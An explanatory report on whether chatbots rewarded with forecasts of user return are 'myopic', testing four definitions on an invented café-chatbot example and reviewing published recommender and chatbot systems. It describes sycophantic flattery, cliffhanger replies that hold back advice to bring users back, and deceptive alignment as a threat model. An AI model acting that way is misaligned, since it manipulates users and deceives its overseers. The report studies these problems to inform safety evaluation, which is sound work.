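# Are AI policies rewarded with predicted outcomes myopic? Four definitions tested

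## The question, and a chatbot to ask it about

In AI safety, *myopia* is a system's tendency to put short-term outcomes first and disregard later consequences. This definition comes from a wiki entry by Dakara and abramdemski on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early discussion of the idea took place. In the extreme case, an agent considers only immediate rewards. Some safety researchers would like to build such agents because they think a system with no stake in the future has little reason to scheme about it.

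The definition is harder to apply when the immediate reward is itself a prediction about the future. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot whose users still find it worth using in a month. Waiting a month to score every reply is slow, so the developer fits a statistical model to old records, uses it to predict whether each user will come back, and rewards the chatbot immediately with that prediction. Training optimizes only the immediate reward, but that reward predicts an outcome a month away. Whether the resulting chatbot counts as myopic depends on the definition, and anyone who has to approve or reject such a system needs to know which definition is relevant to which danger.

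### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Trainers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

The *policy* is the trained system seen as a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is a reply. The *reward* is the number the training process assigns to an action.

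The remaining terms concern time. In many tasks an action affects later rewards as well as its own, and the trainers have to decide how many of those later rewards should count when they reinforce the action. That number is the *horizon*. A softer way to set it is a *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Training then aims at the sum

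$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the immediate reward, $r_1$ the next one, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away still counts for about a third of its face value. With γ at 0, every term after the first vanishes, which is the same as a horizon of one. *Myopic training* is training of this last kind: each action gets reinforced only by its own immediate reward.

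A *value function* gives the expected total of future rewards after a given action in a given situation. A chess move that sacrifices the queen to force checkmate earns no immediate reward but has a very high value.

A *forecaster* is a model, fitted to past records, that predicts a later outcome, here the chance that a user returns within 30 days. The *forecast reward* is that prediction when developers use it to reward the policy for one reply. The *real outcome* is what the user later does or feels. A forecaster and a value function both summarize the future in one number available today, but a value function adds up the policy's own later rewards, whereas a forecaster predicts whatever outcome the developer picked.

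### Three replies to a business plan

Developers have a good reason to want rewards that reflect later outcomes. In late April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and within days began to withdraw it because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers. Tests with a small number of real users before launch did not reveal the problem, because those users liked the model.

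*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, explained that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and was changing its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The post doesn't specify a method, but a forecaster is one obvious candidate. A few months later, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) named a roughly suitable measure. The company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the reasoning that they come back to a product they find useful. But tracking a measure doesn't imply training on it, and the example that follows does not describe ChatGPT.

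A user pastes a plan for a bicycle café into a chatbot and asks whether the plan is any good. The chatbot has only three possible replies. The candid reply works through the figures and concludes that the rent will use up the profit. The flattering reply praises the idea and doesn't mention the rent. The third reply, the "cliffhanger", covers the plan's strengths, says that a single flaw decides whether the plan is good, and offers to explain the flaw tomorrow. The numbers in the table are invented for this example.

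| Reply | Chance of a thumbs-up | Forecast chance of return within 30 days | Real chance of return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Cliffhanger | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The first case is myopic training on thumbs-up clicks, where the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for none. If the policy starts out giving each of the three replies a third of the time, its average reward is about 0.62. Flattery averages 0.18 more than that, candour 0.07 less and the cliffhanger 0.12 less. As in a simplified version of what happened with GPT-4o, the updates therefore move probability towards flattery until the policy produces almost nothing else.

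If the forecast reward is used instead and nothing else changes, the average reward is about 0.67. The cliffhanger is 0.07 above that average, flattery is slightly below it, and candour is 0.07 below it, so the policy ends up holding back half of its advice.

Both runs had a horizon of one, and in the second run no later reward ever strengthened an earlier reply. Yet the winning reply is the one users like least when they read it, and its only advantage is what it makes them do the next day. The puzzle is why a procedure that optimizes only for the present would select that reply.

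The example has two separate faults. The first is that return is only a stand-in for usefulness, and half an answer brings people back without having been useful to them. Better forecasting wouldn't fix this, because the forecast for the cliffhanger is already exactly right, and a perfect forecaster would still favour it by 0.74 to 0.62. The second fault is forecast error. The forecaster puts flattery 0.06 too high and candour 0.02 too low, so it ranks the two in the wrong order. These errors start to matter only if the developers find a way to rule cliffhangers out. The forecast reward would then favour flattery, even though candour has a slightly higher real chance of return.

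The cliffhanger is also realistic. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that in mid-March 2026 OpenAI released an update meant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT's replies, meaning open loops and hooks like "You'll never believe…". Such a habit could have many causes, so it is not evidence that OpenAI rewarded return visits.

A policy with a long horizon can reach the same reply by a different road. Go back to thumbs-up clicks as the reward, but let the training count later clicks in full. Suppose that a user who returns will give three more thumbs-ups on average, and that a user who stays away gives none. The value of a reply is then its immediate chance of a thumbs-up plus three times the real chance of return:

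- candid: 0.55 + 3 × 0.62 = 2.41
- flattering: 0.80 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.60
- cliffhanger: 0.50 + 3 × 0.74 = 2.72

Training again favors the cliffhanger, this time because it loses 0.30 of a thumbs-up today but gains 0.42 of one later. The cliffhanger comes out ahead whenever a returning user is worth more than about 2.1 further thumbs-ups. Anyone would readily call the resulting policy far-sighted. The policy trained one step at a time on forecasts writes the same words to the same user, so a person reading the transcripts could not tell the two policies apart.

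### Why anyone wanted a myopic system

The word "myopia" seems to have entered the safety discussion through a worry about deception. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub, looked for a property that developers could train into a model and then verify by inspecting its internals, since checking behaviour alone would mean trying every possible input. One property he considered was myopia. He described a myopic agent as one that "only considers how best to answer the single ..." in front of it and gives no thought to long-term consequences.

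Hubinger wanted to prevent *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with its own aims behaves well during training so that its trainers leave it alone, then acts on those aims afterwards. This plan makes sense only for a model that has something to gain from cooperating now and defecting later, which a myopic agent does not. Hubinger did not think myopia alone would make a system safe, and he wanted to combine it with a task that was safe to do well and with adversarial training (a deliberate search for inputs on which the model misbehaves).

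The same reasoning applies to milder ways of making later predictions easier. In the comments under the post, Hubinger described a model that learns to imitate a human who is allowed to consult the model. A far-sighted imitator might answer the human's questions with a blank string, because the human would be easier to predict without the model's output to draw on. A myopic imitator would match the human as closely as it could each time.

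*Open Problems with Myopia*, a later post on the same theme, turns the idea into a toy problem. An agent can press a button that brings a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent with a discount factor of zero presses the button, while one that cares about the next episode does not. Not pressing is the toy version of deception, because the agent gives up reward now for reward later. The aim is to build agents that reliably press the button.

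In the café example, when the reward is a thumbs-up, writing the cliffhanger corresponds to holding off from pressing the button, because the policy gives up the 0.80 it would get for flattery and takes 0.50, which only a longer horizon could justify. Myopic training prevents this, as expected from the theory. When the reward is the forecast, writing the cliffhanger corresponds to pressing the button, because it earns the highest reward immediately. A policy that never gives up reward now for reward later will therefore write the cliffhanger every time, so the rule meant to keep the policy from influencing the user's future behaviour now guarantees that it does.

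Safety researchers have nonetheless built this same combination on purpose. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to make an AI agent corrigible, which means willing to let people correct it. The designers let the agent reject updates to itself without penalty. They then have it "myopically optimize for predicted value", where the prediction assumes that it rejects the updates, although it does not in fact reject them. Since the agent could have refused freely, it gains nothing by scheming to avoid an update, and the changed goal removes its reason to refuse. The paper also cites MONA, a 2025 method from Farquhar and colleagues that pairs myopic optimization with a non-myopic objective. One-step training on a long-term prediction can therefore be a safety measure or can lead a chatbot to write cliffhangers, and knowing only that a system is trained this way is not enough to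 separate the good cases from the bad ones.

### A word without a settled meaning

The question is difficult partly because "myopia" never had a fixed definition. Within weeks of Hubinger's post, Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* listed three names for what looked like one cluster of things. Hubinger called it "myopia". Scott Garrabrant called it "stop-gradients", after a technique in neural-network training that lets optimization work through one path of influence but not another. Demski called it "directionality", and used belief as an example. When a belief and the world disagree, a good predictor changes the belief, not the world.

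Being myopic is not quite the same as being one-directional. Wei Dai, commenting on *Partial Agency*, pointed out that a system could ignore all future questions and still tamper with how its *current* answer is scored, for instance by overwriting the score in the computer's memory. That system would be myopic but not one-directional. Demski agreed and added that myopia might be the weaker condition. The objection also applies to the café, because a policy can optimize only for the next reward and still influence the world, or a user, to make that reward bigger.

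Demski then attempted a formal definition. One reader, who had searched the forum for a plain statement of what myopia was, complained of having no idea what Demski meant by the term. About five months later, Demski replied that he had been treating "myopia" as a "focusing object", something to point at while thinking, and that he would probably find any definition too hasty, including his own. This is a sensible way to open up a research topic, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide by Friday whether to approve a chatbot.

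### Training and thinking

The rest of this report relies on a distinction from this period between *myopic training* and *myopic cognition*. Myopic training, as defined above, describes what the developers did, which they can check in their own code. Myopic cognition is a trained policy's own disposition to ignore later consequences when it chooses. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and that nobody had yet worked out exactly what myopic cognition is. For the same reason, the post distinguishes *reward*, which the training environment gives an agent, from *utility*, which the agent internally tries to maximize and which can differ from reward.

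Training strengthened whatever internal process led the policy to write high-scoring cliffhangers, and several quite different processes could have done so. The policy might have learned a habit of style, breaking off halfway whenever someone asks for a verdict. It might instead estimate the forecaster's score for each draft and write to raise that score. Or it might represent the user's return as a goal and plan the reply to achieve it. In the bicycle café example, all three processes produce the same text and receive the same score of 0.74.

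These policies stop behaving alike if the user mentions in passing that the account closes tonight. A policy acting from habit still breaks off its answer halfway. A policy that aims at the return no longer has a reason to leave a cliffhanger, because the user won't be back tomorrow to read the rest. The behavior of a policy that aims at the score depends on whether the forecaster's input includes that part of the conversation.

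Conversely, trainers can count rewards a year into the future and still end up with a policy that acts by reflex and doesn't plan. The trainers' software calculated the values during training, and the policy may have learned only the resulting habits. An evaluator who knows either the horizon or how the policy makes decisions therefore can't infer the other from it.

An evaluator can put four tests to such a chatbot, and it may well pass some of them and fail others:

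- To check the objective, the evaluator counts how many future rewards the training adds up when it reinforces a reply.
- To check the training signal, the evaluator traces which later results find their way back to which replies, including by side routes such as refitting the forecaster on new users.
- To check causal influence, the evaluator looks for anything in the world, the user's wish to come back included, that the policy could change through its reply and thereby raise its reward.
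- To check the policy's own reasoning, the evaluator looks for signs that the trained policy takes later consequences into account when it chooses what to write.

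## What to find out about the system first

Developers who say they reward a chatbot with a forecast of the user's return could mean any of several systems, and the results of the four tests depend on which system it is. An evaluator therefore needs five facts before running any test. The evaluator can find all five in the training code, the data records or the release procedure, without a theory of what goes on inside the policy.

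- What does the forecaster read? It may read only the conversation, up to and including the reply it scores. It may also read what the user did afterwards, in which case the reward can't exist until the user has done it.
- Whose behaviour did the developers fit it to? Old records come from particular people talking to a particular older model. If that model rarely broke off halfway, the records contain few cliffhangers, and the forecaster's score for one is largely a guess.
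- Do the developers freeze the forecaster or refit it? If they refit it on the policy's own conversations, users' responses to this month's replies change the rewards for next month's.
- Does training reinforce each reply alone, or together with later ones? This is the horizon. The phrase "per-reply reward" doesn't settle it, because training can give every reply its own reward and still add the rewards up.
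- How do the developers choose the model they release? A training run leaves behind many *checkpoints*, or saved copies of the policy, and somebody has to pick one. If they pick by real retention, long-term results shape the product even though no reward contained them.

### A forecast that waits for the user

The forecaster's inputs need the most explanation, and the clearest account comes from economics. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) addresses the common problem that the outcome that matters, such as lifetime earnings, arrives years after the decision that depends on it. The paper's solution is the *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome that combines several short-term measurements.

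Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the procedure with a cash payment to the parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether the payment helps the children to finish high school at 18, but only two years have passed. They can take three steps:

1. Find an older dataset on other children that contains both their measurements at age ten (school enrolment, test scores, height) and whether they later graduated. Fit a formula that predicts graduation from the measurements.
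2. Apply the formula to the ten-year-olds in the experiment, which gives each child a predicted chance of graduating.
3. Compare the average prediction for children whose parents got the cash with the average for those whose parents didn't. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

In symbols, the index is

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

where $Y$ is the long-term outcome, $S$ the short-term measurements, $X$ any background facts from before the action, and the average runs over the old data.

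The estimate equals the real effect only under strong assumptions. The cash has to be assigned at random, or as good as at random, which an experiment can arrange. The second assumption, *surrogacy*, is harder to satisfy. It requires that, once the researchers know a child's measurements and background, also knowing whether the parents got the cash doesn't help them predict graduation. In practice this usually means that the cash affects graduation only through the things they measured. If the cash also helps children graduate by improving social skills that nobody measured, the index misses that part of the effect.

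The remaining assumption, *comparability*, is that students with the same measurements have the same chance of graduating in the old data as in the new. You can't test these assumptions with the dataset the method requires, because no group in it has a record of both the action and the final outcome.

Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. In old data from informative adverts, many people who clicked went on to buy. A clickbait advert raises clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks alone will predict sales that don't happen. Adding a second measurement, such as time spent on the seller's website, should reduce the error. The café chatbot would have the same weakness if its developers used a visit the next day to predict satisfaction. Users in the old logs might have come back because the previous answer had helped them, but after a cliffhanger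 they come back because the answer wasn't finished.

All the measurements in $S$ come after the action, which complicates calling a reward "immediate". A training algorithm can credit a reward to one reply, use a horizon of one, and still have to wait a week or half a year for the measurements. The reward then depends partly on what the user actually did in that time.

A forecaster that reads only the conversation isn't a surrogate index in this sense. Its input includes the action itself, the reply, and nothing that happened later, so it doesn't rely on the surrogacy assumption. It does rely on old logs to learn how replies affect users, and those logs may instead reflect which users tend to get which replies. If contented users tend to get cheerful replies and would have come back anyway, the forecaster will wrongly attribute their return to the cheerful replies.

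### How well such forecasts work

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, tried the surrogate index on digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe*, whose parent company helped to pay for the research. The newspaper wanted to choose which subscribers to offer a discount based on the effect on revenue over three years. In August 2018 a weighted lottery gave 806 of about 45,000 subscribers eight weeks at $4.99 a week instead of $6.93, with better odds for people who looked likely to cancel.

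The researchers used six months of data on the revenue from each subscriber and the number of articles the subscriber read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. They knew from older records how such data relate to three-year revenue. This let them predict three-year revenue for everyone in the experiment and learn a rule for who should get the discount.

The rule selected 21% of subscribers, with a predicted gain of $40 per subscriber over three years compared with offering no discounts (95% confidence interval $10 to $75). A second experiment in July 2019, on about 95,000 subscribers and with six different offers, led to another rule with a predicted gain of $30 per subscriber. Yang and colleagues put the total at $4–5 million. That total is also a forecast, because it relies on three-year revenue estimated with the surrogate index.

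The team could run a better check 18 months after the first experiment, using real revenue. They learned one rule from the actual 18-month figures and another from the index's prediction of those figures. The rule learned from the index earned $8 less per subscriber, with an interval from $24 less to $5 more, and the two rules agreed on about 72% of subscribers. The experiment therefore didn't show that either rule earned more. This is encouraging, but a loss near $24 over 18 months would be serious for a method with a predicted gain of $40 over 36 months.

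A rule based on only the first month of measurements didn't reliably beat offering no discounts. The discount lasted eight weeks, so after one month nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up. A chatbot developer who looks only at data from the first few days after a cliffhanger may have the same problem, because those days include the return visit but not any later irritation.

The *Globe* experiments also show that the horizon is a poor guide to timing. The learning procedure made one decision per subscriber and credited it with one number, without adding rewards from later decisions. This is a horizon of one under the definition of myopic training, but the number took six months to arrive and included six months of real payments.

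Bernard and colleagues tested the method more broadly, on nine randomized trials from development economics whose final results came 5 to 20 years after the intervention. The trials covered cash grants, deworming, psychotherapy and several other programmes. For each trial, the researchers hid the real long-term outcomes, estimated the effect with a surrogate index, and compared the estimate with the real effect. All ten variants of the index they tried gave estimates that were too low on average, by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. The average real effect was only 0.105, so the estimates were around half the size they should have been. The researchers suspect that the measurements left out some of the paths by which the programmes worked.

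The shortfall tended to be larger when the real effect was larger. Bernard and colleagues found no sign that the bias depended on how accurately the formula predicted outcomes in the old data. A developer's report that the forecaster does well on past logs therefore doesn't show that it measures the effect of a reply.

Short-term data has sometimes predicted long-term effects well. In a job-training programme in California, Athey and colleagues found that a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the real long-term outcomes. Training a policy is also less demanding than estimating an effect, because Yang and colleagues show that a forecast only has to rank the actions correctly to pick the best one. A forecaster that halves every effect still ranks the replies correctly,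 but it may not if it misses a way that only some replies affect the outcome. For example, if flattery leads to a café failing next year, no measurement from this week will include that harm.

### Who rewards AI systems with forecasts

The best-documented cases are recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next on, for example, a streaming service. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes models at Spotify that predict how strong a habit a listener will form with a podcast. People often don't stick with the shows they are most likely to try, so predicting the habit changes what the system recommends. In one live test, it raised listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the users affected. Maystre, Russo and Zhao also note that a surrogate index has much in common with a value function.

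*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a method that updates its forecast of a recommendation's reward as evidence comes in. The estimate is mostly prediction at first, then relies increasingly on observed outcomes. In an experiment in a recommender with hundreds of millions of users, this worked better than either using short-term proxies or waiting for the full result.

*GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix uses forecasts to train a recommender built on a language model. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each kind of short-term engagement is associated with long-term outcomes, and training gives more weight to the engagements that score well. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) presents a related method for a recommender of "Pins". The method predicts the chain of clicks and saves that would follow if the user opened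 an item, and uses that chain as a proxy for whether the user will return.

An early chatbot example comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to predict whether the user would keep writing and would not ask for a different reply. The chatbot wrote four drafts of each reply, and the system sent the one with the highest score. They didn't train the chatbot on this prediction. Selection alone raised 30-day retention by about 30% compared with sending an unfiltered draft.

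In the same test, the results depended heavily on which outcome the model predicted. A model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. Another that predicted only whether the user would accept the reply made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Someone who used conversation length as a proxy for retention would have chosen the first model, even though it raised retention less.

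In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the Meta AI assistant with a reward based partly on the predicted chance that a user would mark a reply with a heart. They chose the heart in part because it correlates with retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Retention influenced only the choice of which reaction to predict, and the reward itself predicted whether the user would tap the heart. The team left training on retention for future work and warned that such very long-term signals "can be much more difficult to model effectively".

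The most heavily weighted version received 28% more hearts. It also said "bye" about four times as often, because users tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends. So one-step training on a forecast can teach a chatbot to end conversations as well as to prolong them.

The documented system most similar to the café chatbot is another Meta product, the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. The main reward came from a model of which replies paid annotators found more engaging. Other models predicted what users would do, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

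Nie and colleagues decided against using these user forecasts directly in reinforcement learning. One reason was that the forecasts depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, which is the confusion of users with replies described above. Another was that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The forecasts still influenced training by helping to choose which sampled replies the next version would learn to imitate.

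The five facts for the three chatbots look like this:

| | Chai | Meta AI assistant | Meta's AI characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the forecaster reads | Recent conversation and the reply | Up to ten earlier turns, the user's message and the reply | Character description, conversation so far and the reply |
| Whose behaviour it predicts | Chai users | Meta AI users | Users of the characters; annotators for the main reward |
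| Frozen or refitted | Fitted before each test | Fitted before training | Reward models retrained in successive cycles |
| What training reinforces | Nothing; the forecast picks among four drafts | Each reply alone | Each reply alone |
| How developers compare versions | Live tests, some lasting 30 days | Live test counting hearts | Live tests lasting seven days |

Meta had a practical reason to keep refitting its model of annotators' preferences, because a frozen model became much less accurate on new conversations within three months. A model from September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on data from its own period, but only 57.5% of the time on data from the end of December, when guessing would give 50%. A refitted model reached 74.2%.

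The live tests also mattered because they showed that the reward could rise without improving the real outcome. For the twelfth version of the characters, the reward model fitted to user conversations scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, which was unusually often, but measured depth of engagement was 2.9% lower than before. The team afterwards treated such high figures as a warning.

None of these accounts describes a chatbot whose training reward is the predicted chance that a user will return within a month, though each part of that setup is in use somewhere. Spotify predicts months-long habits, Meta trains chatbots on predicted reactions, and Chai measures which chatbot keeps its users for 30 days. Other models could supply a chatbot's reward from later behaviour. For example, *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) trains a language model to infer from people's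 clicks and reworded queries how satisfied they were with an AI-written search summary. Using that inference to reward the system that writes the summaries would be a further step.

Little else is public. OpenAI's posts on return visits and long-term satisfaction don't explain how either is used in training. Nie and colleagues describe the methods behind the companion chatbots Character.AI and Replika as opaque. For most products, an evaluator will have to get the five facts from the developer.

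### Five versions of the café chatbot

The rest of the analysis uses five versions of the chatbot from the bicycle café example. In each, the developers first fit the forecaster to the logs of an older chatbot. Version A is the simplest, and each of the others differs from it in one way.

| Version | What the forecaster reads | Frozen or refitted | What reinforces a reply | Checkpoint released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
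| A | The conversation up to and including the reply | Frozen | Its own forecast reward | The last one |
| B | The same, plus the user's behaviour in the following week | Frozen | Its own forecast reward | The last one |
| C | As in A | Refitted every month on logs the policy produced | Its own forecast reward | The last one |
| D | As in A | Frozen | The forecast rewards summed over the whole conversation | The last one |
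| E | As in A | Frozen | Its own forecast reward | The one with the best measured 90-day retention |

Version A is the system from earlier that learned to write cliffhangers. Its developers could run the whole training without users. The policy writes replies to stored conversations, the forecaster scores them, and training updates the policy using those scores. The rewards would be the same even if every user quit the next day.

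Version B, by contrast, needs a user to receive the reply and a week to pass afterwards. A user who comes back on the second day has already returned within 30 days, so the forecaster can give a reward of 1 without predicting anything. It only has to predict the outcome for users who stay away all week.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 60% of users come back within the week after a cliffhanger, 42% after a candid reply and 40% after flattery, and that the forecaster gives everyone else a 0.35 chance of returning later. The average rewards are then:

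- cliffhanger: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.74
- candid: 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.35 ≈ 0.62
- flattering: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.61

Version A wrongly ranks flattery above candour. Version B ranks them correctly because most of its reward is now observed rather than predicted. The cliffhanger ranks first in both versions because the user's return is still only a proxy for usefulness.

In version C, the forecaster's data includes the effects of the policy's past behavior. If January's users tire of half-answers and stop coming back, February's forecaster can learn this and lower the reward for cliffhangers, or raise the reward if users do come back. Each update still uses a horizon of one.

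Version D keeps the frozen forecaster but extends the horizon to the end of the conversation. A reply also gets credit for the forecasts attached to later replies, so the policy can increase its reward by steering the conversation towards points where the forecasts are high, or by making the conversation longer.

Version E has an identical training run to version A, but afterwards the developers give several checkpoints to separate groups of users, wait 90 days, and release the one that retained the most users. Meta does something similar with its characters, but over a week. Those characters also resemble version C because their reward models change from cycle to cycle. Real products will often mix the versions in this way, and an evaluator then has to examine each difference from version A separately.

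## Checking the objective: how many future rewards count

An evaluator can run this test by reading the training code to see which rewards are used to reinforce each reply. If only the reply's own reward is used, the discount factor is zero and the system counts as myopic.

By this test, versions A, B, C and E of the café chatbot are myopic. The delay in version B, the refits in version C and the choice of checkpoint in version E affect the result, but none of them adds one reply's reward to another's number. Version D does, so it is not myopic.

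The number of future rewards depends on what you treat as one action. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and version A gives every token credit for the whole reply's forecast. Training therefore reinforces the opening words of a cliffhanger for a hook that comes two hundred words later. The horizon is one if each reply is an action, but it extends to the end of the reply if each token is an action. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo deals with this by treating whatever a system thinks or writes before it affects the world as part of a single action. That works well for a chatbot, but it's less reassuring for an agent that spends a day sending emails before it reports back, because a horizon of one report would cover the whole day.

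Even scoring each token separately doesn't fully isolate it from later tokens. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) points out that in a standard language model, later predictions draw on earlier computations, so training also shapes those earlier computations to be useful later. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". In informal experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, blocking this effect reduced performance minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones.

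### A weight for every decision and reward

Demski's formal definition, which he himself considered too hasty, covers more than the extreme case. His *generalized objective* gives each decision its own list of weights. Number the decisions and the rewards in order, and let $f_n(i)$ be the weight that decision $n$ gives to reward $i$. *Absolute myopia* is then

$$f_n(i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

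This test is equivalent to checking whether the discount factor is zero, and it gives the same five verdicts. In version D, every forecast reward in the conversation has a weight of 1 for each reply.

Demski also proposed a broader criterion, under which an objective is myopic if its weights can't be written as a function of $i$ alone. The same reward then has different weights at different decisions, which is usually called *dynamic inconsistency*. Version A meets this criterion because the second reward has a weight of 0 at the first reply and 1 a turn later. At the first reply, the objective therefore favours losing all of the second reward for an immediate gain of 0.01.

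Ordinary discounting isn't inconsistent in this way. With γ at 0.9, a reward's weight grows as it gets closer, but the weights of all other future rewards grow by the same factor, so the system makes the same trade-offs at every step. By the broader criterion, such a system isn't myopic, even though a reward fifty steps away has only about half a percent of the weight of an immediate one.

Version D's weights agree within one conversation but are dynamically inconsistent across conversations. Suppose a user talks to the chatbot on Monday and starts a new conversation on Tuesday. Tuesday's rewards have no weight in the objective for Monday's replies but full weight in the objective for Tuesday's. This wouldn't matter for a chess program, because nothing it does in one game affects the next, but it does matter for a chatbot whose replies affect whether the user returns. The broader criterion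 therefore classes all five versions as myopic, so it is little use for telling them apart, and absolute myopia is the better check.

Demski noticed that his definition fails to exclude self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose several predictions would each come true if announced. A predictor can choose the one that is easiest to get right, and it gains the extra accuracy on that same prediction, without giving any weight to later ones. The definition also fails to exclude the cliffhanger, because the cliffhanger's whole reward comes with the reply itself.

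### Turning a goal into a score

In the comments under Demski's definition, Hubinger said he thought even absolute myopia was too weak to prevent deceptive alignment, because it doesn't specify whether the objective concerns the state of the world, the agent's own experience, or only the agent's output. He worried that an objective about the world could too easily turn into long-term planning, and that an agent with an objective about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself. He wanted an objective that concerns only the output and disregards all of its effects. Another commenter added that "output" should mean the output as the program formally defines it. If it meant the physical state of some memory cells, the objective would again be about the world.

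Demski replied that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs. For example, if the goal is for the user to come back, each possible reply can be scored by the chance that the user returns after it. Choosing the reply with the highest score is then the same as pursuing the goal. Version A's forecaster produces such scores. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the similar but more general point that every sequence of actions fits some myopic objective, so knowing that an agent is myopic is not enough to guarantee that it is safe.

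Demski assumed that Hubinger wanted to exclude such rewritten goals by requiring a sufficiently simple objective. Hubinger replied that simplicity wasn't quite the right measure, and that the objective should be a function of the output that doesn't depend on the output's consequences.

Simplicity would be the wrong requirement. A very simple forecaster that checks only whether a reply promises more tomorrow could still predict return visits fairly well. "Write what an experienced business adviser would write" is a very complicated objective, but scoring a reply against it doesn't require considering how the reply will affect the user.

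### Two ways to read the repair

Version A satisfies Hubinger's condition if the condition is about how the score is calculated, but not if it is about what the score describes.

On the calculation reading, the condition holds if the reward can be calculated without waiting for anything to happen after the reply. Version A meets it because the forecaster calculates 0.74 from a conversation and a reply, whether or not the user ever sees the reply. Version B fails because the user's behaviour over the following week is one of its inputs. Ngo calls this kind of arrangement "semi-myopic". The training algorithm still uses only one reward per action, but whoever assigns the reward has already seen some of the results. Version D also fails because the total for the first reply depends on what the real or simulated user writes next.

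Under the content reading, the result depends on what the number represents. The developers fitted the forecaster to predict whether users return, and a return is a consequence of the reply, so Version A fails. The other four versions fail too.

| Version | Discount factor of zero | Calculated without consequences | Content free of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | No |
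| C | Yes | Within a month; each refit brings in users' reactions | No |
| D | No | No | No |
| E | Yes | Yes, until the developers choose a checkpoint | No |

The content reading seems closer to what Hubinger wanted, but it can classify identical training runs differently. Suppose a second developer pays a panel of editors to rate the style of the three replies, and their ratings happen to equal the forecasts of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.74. Training on either set of scores would produce the same updates, yet only the editors' scores would satisfy the condition. The classification depends on where the scores came from, which is not an input to training.

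An evaluator can still find out where the scores came from, which is worth doing because the two sets would soon diverge. As the developers improve the forecaster, its scores track return visits more closely, whereas better editors would be better judges of style and might well mark down a reply that stops halfway.

Hubinger and Mark Xu later took up the same difficulty from the agent's side in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021). They distinguish agents by what their goals are about. For example, their twitch-bot values only the act of twitching, while a paperclip maximizer values a state of the world. You usually can't tell the two kinds apart by behaviour, because for most agents of one kind you can construct one of the other kind that behaves identically. There are exceptions in very small worlds. If the world is a single switch and the agent flips it every time, its goal can't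 simply be one position of the switch.

Xu and Hubinger suggest choosing whichever description is simpler. If the café chatbot breaks off its replies halfway with every user, "it prefers unfinished replies" is enough to describe its behavior. If it used cliffhangers on curious users, flattery on anxious ones and a promised reminder on forgetful ones, "it prefers that users return" would be simpler than a list of the replies it prefers. The reward doesn't determine which kind of goal a policy has either. According to Xu and Hubinger, policies with different kinds of goals can all be optimal for the same reward, and which one training produces depends on the sort of solution it tends to find.

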